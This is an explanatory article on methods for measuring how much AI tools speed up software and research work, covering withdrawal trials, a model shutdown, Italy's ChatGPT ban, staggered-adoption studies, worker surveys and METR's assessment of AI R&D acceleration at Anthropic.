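A withdrawal trial can exaggerate how well a treatment works. Lehert (2026), in *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials*, reviewed 36 such trials. On average, 62% of patients went on to be randomized. The others often hadn't benefited enough, so the results apply mainly to people the drug helps. Likewise, people who tried AI and found it useless have probably stopped using it, and a trial of current users would miss them. If the heaviest users refused to take part, that would bias the result the other way.

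Lehert also points out that a drug that does nothing for the disease can still beat a placebo if patients become dependent on it and feel worse when they stop. Heilman and colleagues raised a similar objection to taking Copilot away from engineers: the trial would measure the effect of losing AI, not of never having had it. Suppose a developer who had never used AI would take 100 minutes for a task, and takes 70 with it. After two years of relying on AI, the same developer might need 120 minutes by hand because of lost skill, or 90 because of what AI taught them:

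| Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Saving from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100, never used AI | 70 | 30% |
| 120, after losing skill | 70 | 42% |
| 90, after learning from AI | 70 | 22% |

Each of the three savings is the correct answer to a different question. A company that wants to know how much an outage would slow down its developers needs the figure for those developers as they are now. Someone asking how much faster AI research is going than it would have without AI needs the 30% figure.

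Any trial that takes AI away from experienced users has this problem, including METR's. It also matters whether the people around a participant use AI. In Oh and colleagues' study, one graduate student's professor had told them to use a language model to get paperwork over with. Someone who gives up AI in such a workplace still has to keep up with colleagues who use it, which they wouldn't have to do if nobody had it.

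Researchers could track people for longer after they lose AI. If task times without AI fell from 120 minutes to 105 over two months, at least some of the initial gap would reflect the disruption of losing AI or a reversible loss of skill. But heavy users are unlikely to accept two months without AI.

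## What do shutdowns, bans and staggered rollouts show?

Sometimes a government order or a technical failure takes AI away from people who would not have agreed to give it up. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment and compare the users' work before, during and after the interruption. Users can't opt out, so the data include the heaviest users. If the interruption comes without warning, users also can't hold back difficult tasks beforehand.

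An interruption measures uplift only under three conditions:

- Its timing is unrelated to how much work the users would otherwise have done.
- The users have no ready substitute. If they do, the comparison measures the difference between the tool and the substitute.
- Nothing else that affects their output, such as a public holiday, changes at the same moment.

A comparison group unaffected by the interruption helps with the third condition, because a holiday or a slow month usually affects both groups. Researchers subtract the comparison group's change from the change among users who lost AI, a method called difference-in-differences.

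### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US export-control order cut off all customers' access until July 1. Users had no influence over these dates, so the shutdown meets the first condition about as well as any event could. But users could still use Claude Opus 4.8, and most of them did. Hua, who studied the shutdown, therefore measured the value of one model over another, as METR's randomized comparison did, rather than the value of having AI at all. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, Fable 5 solved 80.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%.

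Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that credits the model by name. Hua searched the public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, for these lines. The search found 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never credited Fable 5. Here is what happened to the 297:

| Period in 2026 | Share of Claude-credited pull requests naming Fable 5 | Share of all their pull requests merged within 7 days |
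|---|---|---|
| Before release (May 26 to June 9) | – | 92.7% |
| Available (June 9 to 12) | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Shut down (June 15 to 30) | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| Restored (July 2 to 15) | 26.9% | 90.5% |

Hua's main analysis uses the pull requests that credit Claude and fits the equation

Y = α + γ + β₀·Before + β₁·Available + β₃·Restored + ε

where Y is 1 if the developer's pull request was merged within seven days and 0 if not. There is a separate α for each developer, which absorbs lasting differences between people, and a separate γ for each day, which absorbs anything that affected everyone that day. Each β is the difference between that period and the shutdown for Fable 5 users, beyond any change in the comparison group.

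The estimated effect of having access to Fable 5, the average of β₁ and β₃, is 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Because developers didn't always use Fable 5 when they had access, Hua also divided the estimate by the 54-point difference in use, as researchers do to correct for noncompliance. That gives an effect of 2.7 points for a pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

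The coefficient β₀ is a check on the method. Nobody had Fable 5 before its release or during the shutdown, so β₀ should be close to zero. The estimate is −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). The interval includes zero, but the estimate is further from zero than the effect Hua was trying to measure, so the study can't distinguish a small benefit from ordinary drift between the groups.

A bigger problem is that the merge rate is a poor measure of speed. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who wrote the code merged 95% of them themselves, typically within half an hour, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. A developer who took twice as long to write the same code would have the same merge rate.

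The number of pull requests is more informative. The Fable 5 users opened 4.8 a day each before the release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 afterwards, so they did not visibly slow down. But Hua had no reliable comparison group for this measure. Hua also had no record of working hours, so developers could have kept up by working longer.

Hua also couldn't see most of the work. Only 84 of the 253 developers active during the shutdown credited Claude in any pull request, and the main estimate for that period covers about 7% of the group's pull requests. Some of the rest may have come from other companies' agents. Including every pull request gives an effect of 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but developers credited Fable 5 in only 14% of these when it first came out and 2% after it returned, so this estimate would hide most of any benefit.

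The third condition is also doubtful for July. Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on June 30, and limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 until July 7. The daily terms in the equation remove the effect of the July 4 holiday if it affected both groups equally, but they don't remove the effect of the limit, which applied only to Fable 5.

The shutdown is good evidence that the amount of work developers finish does not collapse when they lose the best available model for 19 days, but it is weak evidence about how much time the better model saves them.

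### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban late that month. An early analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, but that their release rate quickly recovered.

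Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no significant overall effect on output. It followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. About 23% of users produced something on an average day. The ban changed this share by +0.6 percentage points, and the standard error implies an interval from about −0.9 to +2.1. However, 1.4% of users closed an issue (a reported bug or request) on an average day, and the ban lowered this share by about 0.45 points, or almost a third.

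Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave novices code with errors they struggled to spot, though it may also have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same ban. The study followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4%, and novices' output fell the most. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to see the effect, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback.

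A longer period also leaves more time for something else to change. The four weeks of the ban included Easter, which Kreitmeir and Raschky had left out. If Italian developers took more time off than French and Portuguese ones, the ban would look more harmful than it was. Data on 88,022 people doesn't solve this, because there was only one ban, in one country, and anything else that affected Italian developers that month would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested for such differences by pretending the ban had started a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022, and found no effect in either case.

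The ban fails the second condition more clearly. Google searches for virtual private networks, which let people appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained legal. Bonabi and colleagues report that workarounds and substitutes are unlikely to have changed their results much. Still, the ban at most shows the effect of losing one chatbot in early 2023, when far fewer developers depended on AI.

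### Could researchers use outages?

AI services also have outages, usually lasting hours rather than weeks. Outages are more frequent than bans, so researchers can average over many of them, and a coincidence such as Easter matters less. But some outages happen because too many people are using the service at once, so they come when users are busiest, which breaks the first condition. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing users of the failed service with users of a rival service during the same hours.

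Developers can also postpone work until the service returns, as they can in a short paid trial, so counting only the work finished during the outage would exaggerate the loss. Counting the whole week's work would avoid this, but the effect would be hard to detect. Even if a developer worked half as fast for three hours of a 40-hour week, the week's output would fall by less than 4%.

During an outage, people also keep what they have learned from the AI. If the call center workers mentioned earlier were faster during outages because their assistant had taught them something, comparing outages with normal days would understate its benefit.

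### Comparing early and late adopters

Companies adopt AI tools at different times, which gives researchers many more cases than shutdowns do. They can compare companies that have just adopted a tool with companies that have not adopted it yet. Suppose two companies finish the following numbers of tasks per week:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that adopts AI | 50 | 62 | +12 |
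| Company still without AI | 40 | 46 | +6 |

The second company improved by six tasks without AI. If the first company would also have improved by six without AI, it would have reached 56, so AI added the other six tasks, a gain of 11%. The first company's higher starting point doesn't matter, because the method compares changes.

The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption, that both companies would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted AI. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe how the first company would have done without AI. "The same amount" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the same number of tasks or the same percentage. The second company grew by 15%. If the first would also have grown by 15% without AI, it would have reached 57.5 tasks, and AI added only 8%.

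Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. This can reveal a company that was already growing faster, but not one that adopted AI in the same month it started a big new project.

Staggered adoption creates another problem when researchers compare new adopters with companies that already have AI. Suppose AI adds ten tasks a week in a company's first six months and 20 after that. Company A adopts it in January and company B in July. In July, B gains ten tasks from adopting AI, and A also gains ten because its benefit has grown. Subtracting A's gain from B's gives an estimated effect of zero, although AI helped both. Bonabi and colleagues cite this kind of bias as one reason to prefer a sudden ban that affects everyone at once. Researchers can also avoid it by comparing adopters only with companies that don't have AI yet, but there are fewer of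 those every year.

### More code, but how much more software?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used staggered adoption to study 718 firms. The data came from Jellyfish, which helps firms track the work of their engineering teams. It covered about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

Coding assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. AI agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

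However, the firms did not finish significantly more work. Chen and Stratton counted tasks that a firm had completed and put into use, as well as whole projects or features. For agents, they could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Fewer but larger tasks could have hidden a gain, so they used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown.

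They trace the missing output to code review. An engineer with an agent can produce code faster than colleagues can check it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more of the proposed changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among individual developers on GitHub, with much larger numbers. These are the combined effects of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents:

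| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 290% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

A release is a finished version of a program that others can install, but some releases may not matter much to users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after launch.

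They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If the amount of code grows by a factor A while the human work stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the percentage by which output would rise with 1% more code, and ρ depends on how easily code can replace human work. Their estimates imply that ρ is −3, meaning that code is a poor replacement for review and planning. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code would raise output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Raising output further would require more human work at the later stage, or AI that can do that work too.

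### Why do the two studies differ so much?

Demirer and colleagues calculate the 180% rise in commits by averaging each developer's percentage change, so it does not measure the rise in total commits. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%, from 101 to 112. This matters because less active developers had the largest percentage gains. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

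Chen and Stratton also count a firm as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tool, which lowers their estimates. Demirer and colleagues cover only public projects, where a developer can often merge code without waiting for a colleague, so their measures of coding are probably a poor guide to what happens inside a company.

### When companies choose for themselves

In both studies, the people using AI or their employers chose when to adopt it. A company may buy an AI tool because its business is growing quickly, which makes the tool look better than it is. Another may buy one because it has fallen behind or plans to cut staff, which makes the tool look worse. Companies may also train their staff or change how they review code at the same time, and the estimated effect of AI would include the effects of those changes.

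Chen and Stratton argue that the timing is partly arbitrary, because security checks, legal approval and small pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. That is plausible, but a company about to start a big project may speed up the purchase.

Developers may adopt a tool just when they have a lot to do, so Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with someone who had also submitted a pull request at the matching time. They also applied their method to two tools without AI, a paid GitHub account and a file used to package software, and found very small effects. This suggests that adopting a new tool isn't by itself associated with a lasting increase in work, though developers may have more ambitious plans when they start using an AI agent.

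Engineers at a company that hasn't bought AI may still use it on their own accounts, so treating that company as an example of work without AI can underestimate the benefit. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues used each comparison developer's output from one year earlier. But anything else that changed between the two years can then look like an effect of AI.

### Randomizing the order of a rollout

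A company that can't give everyone a new tool at once could draw lots to decide who gets it first. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. With 60 teams, for example, the company might give an agent to 20 more randomly chosen teams each month. Researchers could compare 20 teams that have the agent with 40 that don't in the first month, and 40 with 20 in the second. Fast growth or a busy month at the company wouldn't bias the comparison, because all the teams belong to the same company and chance decides their order. Nobody has to give up a tool they already have, and people are probably more willing to wait for a new one.

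One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called staged rollouts an underused opportunity, because companies often release products in stages anyway and would only need to coordinate with academics. Even without a lottery, the order may be close to random if it depends on something like server capacity or geography. A staged rollout is less useful if the company starts with its most enthusiastic teams.

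A rollout across teams misses effects on the whole company. If teams with the agent send more code to a shared group of reviewers, teams without it will also wait longer, which makes the agent look more useful than it is. Randomizing across companies would avoid this, but *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) describes such experiments as generally infeasible. It instead uses the timing of a review that made firms more likely to adopt GitHub Copilot. A year after the review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting to be reviewed. As in an encouragement design, a difference this small requires a much larger sample. The study measures hiring and employment, not output per person.

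An AI company could get better evidence by randomly choosing which business customers get its next agent first. Nearly all of them would already use an older agent, so the trial would measure how much the new agent improves on the old one.

### Short losses and whole teams

A shutdown or outage, like a short paid trial, measures only how much people lose in the short run when they can't use AI. A company that went without AI for several years would adapt in ways a 19-day shutdown can't show, such as hiring more engineers, training them differently or taking on other projects.

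Records of adoption are closer to a no-AI control group because they show how people worked before they had AI, including some who would now refuse to work without it. Jellyfish's data, for instance, begin before GitHub Copilot's release in 2022. But the records describe old projects, done when colleagues had no AI either, so they are less useful for measuring what a developer would lose today by working without AI.

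Studies of whole firms also include work that task-level trials leave out. METR's trials counted the time developers spent fixing their own code after a review, but not the reviewer's time. If AI saves the developer two hours but adds an hour and a half to the reviewer's work, the trial records a saving of two hours, while the team saves only half an hour.

Firm output can also miss benefits, such as engineers finishing the same work in fewer hours or a company doing it with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, but their estimate for engineers was imprecise enough to allow a fall of up to 13.8%. If output had risen by the full 12% they couldn't rule out while the number of engineers fell by 13.8%, output per engineer would have risen by about 30% (1.12 / 0.862). Both extremes together are unlikely, but a firm that ships little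 more software than before may still be producing noticeably more per engineer.

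## If AI changes which tasks people do, what does uplift mean?

Even if every developer agreed to work without AI and did so, METR would still have to decide which tasks to time. People with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped, so estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI may mean measuring a workload that nobody would have taken on.

### Three answers from one week

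Suppose someone works 40 hours a week. A core task takes them 2 hours with or without AI. A dashboard, which displays data as charts, takes 10 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. Their employer values each core task at 2 points and each dashboard at 1.5, and has use for only ten dashboards a week.

Without AI, an hour of core work produces 1 point and an hour of dashboard work produces 0.15, so the worker does 20 core tasks and no dashboards. With AI, an hour of dashboard work produces 1.5 points, so the worker builds all ten dashboards and spends the other 30 hours on 15 core tasks.

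| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix: 20 core tasks | 40 | 40 | 1.0x |
| New mix: 15 core tasks, 10 dashboards | 130 | 40 | 3.25x |

The value of the week's work rises from 40 points to 45, or 1.125x. All three figures are correct, but the 3.25x comes from comparing the real week with a hypothetical 130-hour week, in which 100 hours would be spent on dashboards worth 15 points in total.

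METR calls these uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. The first two are both speed uplift, measured on different sets of tasks. If people divide their time sensibly, value uplift lies between them. Uplift on old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has sped up, while uplift on new tasks exaggerates it. The new-task measure counts nine hours saved on every dashboard, even though the worker would never have spent those hours without AI. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it quick.

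Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem. If the price of beef doubles, people buy more chicken. Pricing last year's shopping basket overstates how much worse off they are because it ignores the switch, while pricing this year's basket understates it. METR treats the time a task takes as its price, which AI lowers. It traces the inequalities to Konüs's 1924 work on price indices.

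The more AI changes how long tasks take relative to each other, the more the uplift figures differ. In one of METR's examples, an engineer writes documents and pull requests, and AI doubles the speed of the pull requests only. Uplift is 33% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones, which is close enough for most purposes. In another example, pull requests take five times as long as documents without AI and equally long with it. Uplift is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

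The ordering can also fail, because people choose tasks by how much they think AI helps and for other reasons, such as wanting to learn a tool. If the dashboards in the first example were worth only 0.5 points each and the worker built them anyway because it was fun, the week's value would fall from 40 points to 35. Value uplift would be 0.875x, lower than the uplift on either set of tasks.

### Which figure does each trial measure?

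The answer depends on what participants know about their access to AI when they choose their tasks.

| Design | When participants choose tasks | Closest figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's two developer trials | Knowing that any task may have to be done without AI | Between old-task and new-task uplift |
| A list of planned work, written by people who expect to have AI | Before randomization, as if they will have AI | New-task uplift |
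| Fixed tasks taken from records of work before AI | Never, because researchers choose | Old-task uplift |
| Randomizing people or weeks, encouragement, staggered rollouts, shutdowns | After they know whether they have AI | Value uplift, if researchers can measure value |

METR thinks that developers in its first trial mostly chose the tasks they would have chosen anyway, so speed and value uplift were probably similar. By late 2025 this was less likely. In the example, if a coin flip decides whether AI is allowed on each dashboard, a worker expects a dashboard to take 5.5 hours, which is far too long for 1.5 points. They would therefore submit only core tasks, and the trial would show no speedup. Disallowing AI on only one task in six would reduce the expected time to 2.5 hours, which is still too long.

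This complicates METR's argument that withheld tasks make its estimate a lower bound. If developers withhold dashboards, the estimate of 1.0x is far below the 3.25x speedup on their new tasks, but only slightly below the 1.125x uplift in value. Asking developers to list all their planned work would recover the missing dashboards, but it would also move the estimate toward 3.25x and leave it further from the value uplift than before. (METR's logarithmic regression would give about 2.5x.) Developers would also need to mark which tasks on the list they would drop without AI.

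The designs in the last row let people choose their work freely, as value uplift requires, but researchers then have to put a value on different kinds of output. In the example, counting finished tasks gives an uplift of 1.25x (25 tasks against 20), because a dashboard counts as much as a core task.

In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026), an economist at METR, suggests ways to learn about value without taking AI away, such as adding five minutes of the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots to a task and observing whether people still do it. The worker in the example would drop dashboards once each took more than an hour and a half, because core work would then be a better use of the time. Researchers could infer that a dashboard, which takes one hour, is worth 1.5 hours of core work. Ten dashboards therefore add the equivalent of five hours to a 40-hour week, which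 is the 12.5% gain in value.

Few people would refuse a half-hour delay, so imposing delays could work even with participants who refuse the no-AI condition. This works best for low-value tasks, where a short delay is enough to change people's minds about doing them. To measure the value of a task that a developer would do even if it took 20 hours, researchers would have to impose delays that nobody would accept. The delay also has to occupy the person's attention, or they will do something else while they wait.

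### When the finished work differs

AI may change the result of a task even when the task stays the same, as some developers in METR's second trial reported. The first trial also provides some evidence of this. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, compared the code that ten developers in that trial wrote when METR allowed AI and when it didn't. Their pull requests added about 1.8 times as many lines with AI allowed (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57).

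Extra lines of code can be useful tests or pointless repetition, which bias the measured time saving in opposite directions. Suppose a bug takes 100 minutes to fix by hand and 75 with AI, and the developer then spends 15 more minutes getting AI to write tests they would otherwise have skipped. The trial records a saving of 10%, although AI would save 25% on the fix alone. But if the fix takes 75 minutes because the developer accepted bloated code that colleagues will struggle to maintain, the recorded saving of 25% is too high.

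Researchers could agree with each developer beforehand on which tests and documents a finished task includes. They could also ask reviewers to rate the work without knowing whether AI was used, though reviewers may recognize AI-written code. Neither step is needed if AI only changes how the code looks, but researchers can't know whether that is the case without ratings.

### Asking people what AI is worth

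The usual alternative to a control group is to ask people what they would have done without AI. METR's survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about speed once and about value in three ways:

- how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
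- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question, while the median estimate of speedup was 3x. METR had expected the speedup estimates to be higher than the value estimates, because people who think about their current tasks are estimating new-task uplift, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

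The answers were fairly consistent. The value measures were moderately correlated, and METR removed only 10 of 359 people for answers that contradicted each other or made no sense. But some differences are hard to explain. The questions about months and about the fraction of value should have produced nearly equivalent answers, but didn't. Someone who would have produced half as much value in a month would need two months to produce the same amount. METR also expected answers about copies to be higher than answers about months, because people working in parallel get in each other's way, but didn't clearly find this.

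Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who believes that AI doubles their output when it really adds 20% can still answer every question consistently. The median respondent put the value uplift for March 2025 at 1.3x, which METR notes is close to what developers in its first trial believed at the time. AI had actually slowed those developers down, so the median answer matches a belief that was wrong, at least for them. Respondents' stated willingness to give up salary for AI also fits their other answers, but that question was just as hypothetical.

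METR gives other reasons for doubt. Its own staff, who know about the perception gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may be better calibrated, may have overcorrected, or may do different work. Seven respondents answered 10x or more on at least two value questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views on AI.

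The survey lets METR ask directly about value, which its trials can't measure, and reach people who would never agree to work without AI. But the question is also hardest for these people. A developer who hasn't written code by hand for a year has to rely on memory to imagine a month without AI, and their work has changed since then. METR suggests asking managers, who see more people's work and may have less reason to exaggerate. It also plans to survey the same people again, which would show whether the 2.5x they predicted for March 2027 matches what they report then.

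Surveys inside AI companies have the same weaknesses and often smaller samples. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the staff survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In another Anthropic survey, in March, the median estimate of AI's effect on productivity was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, considers this very unlikely.

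Chat transcripts can replace people's memories, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had a language model make these estimates for conversations with Claude. They applied the typical time saving, 80%, to whole categories of work in which people use Claude, and concluded that Claude raises productivity by roughly 17%. METR thinks this result is probably too high. Claude may translate a paragraph five times as fast as a person, but people may ask for many translations they would never have made by hand, and the rest of a translator's work may not speed up nearly as much.

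### Inferring uplift from lines of code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried to infer from this how much AI speeds up a researcher's work overall.

The simplest version of the model treats research output as the product of code and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and AI helps only with code, then multiplying code by 8 multiplies output by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

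This version assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. They might spend less, if the extra code is of little use without more thinking and experiments, or more, if code can stand in for other work. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces another. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in the best way and finds that the elasticity hardly matters:

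| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed to get 8x the code | Time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much. That frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out, but only because the eightfold increase in code is close to e², or about 7.4.

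The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa uses 50% because most people he asked found it reasonable. The simple formula gives 1.9x if the share is 30% and 4.3x if it is 70%.

The result also depends on how valuable the new code is. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function, as in METR's first trial, it falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x. But Kwa points out that code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then more than tripled. Longer code can't easily explain the later rise, because newer models don't seem to write much longer code than earlier ones. He settles on about 2.5x, which would be higher if AI also helps with work other than coding.

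Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, suggests that AI-written code could be 1.5 times as long and half of it could be nearly worthless, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6x.

Kwa's model assumes that a researcher without AI would have written as much code as people did in 2021–2024 and divided their time as they did then. Nobody observed such a researcher in 2026. The model's weakest assumption is that people divide their time well, which rules out Cadillac tasks that aren't worth the time they take. A study of GitHub developers by Demirer and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Its estimates correspond to an elasticity of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it. With that value, AI would have to make coding about 270 times as fast to explain Anthropic's eightfold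 increase in code. Either research at Anthropic is very different from public software projects, or much of the new code adds little.

The calculation is still useful because it shows what someone who thinks the uplift is small has to believe about the code. Anthropic could check much of this with its own data, for example by measuring how much time staff spend coding and having reviewers judge a sample of old and new code.

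### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's rate of progress is closer to what METR ultimately wants to measure than one person's output is. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

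The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Current rate relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x (confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
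| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers, which it says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

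The counterfactual is that progress would have continued at its earlier rate. Researchers who compare early and late adopters can subtract what would have happened anyway, but METR can't, because no similar company went without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 2x as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress would have been 1.2x as fast without AI, so AI multiplied it by 1.67 (2 / 1.2). With the 1.4x figure, AI would have multiplied it by only 1.3.

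Anthropic's staff also had Claude throughout the earlier period, so the comparison is between more AI help and less, as in a trial that uses an older model as the control. It leaves out whatever AI was already contributing in 2024.

Readers can't check the most important step because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose what kinds of evidence were missing, and it warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removals matter because the public data suggest a smaller change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased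 models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

The assessment has advantages over a trial. Nobody could refuse to take part or withhold a task, and the measure counts only work that led to better models, so building unneeded dashboards would not raise it. It also includes research that AI agents do on their own. These are good reasons to believe progress at Anthropic has sped up. The case that AI caused most of the speedup rests largely on METR's judgment of evidence that few people have seen, and benchmark scores may not reflect ability on less well-defined work.

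Inferring a person's uplift from a company's progress is even harder, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula in which the overall speedup is the researchers' speedup to the power of 0.55, if compute stays the same. By this formula, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the rate of progress, and 2.5 times as fast to produce the 1.67x speedup attributed to AI.

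Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets much higher figures from the same assessment. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, reasons that models improve through better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments, and if these matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to perhaps 10x, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, but that is again their own estimate of what they would do without AI.
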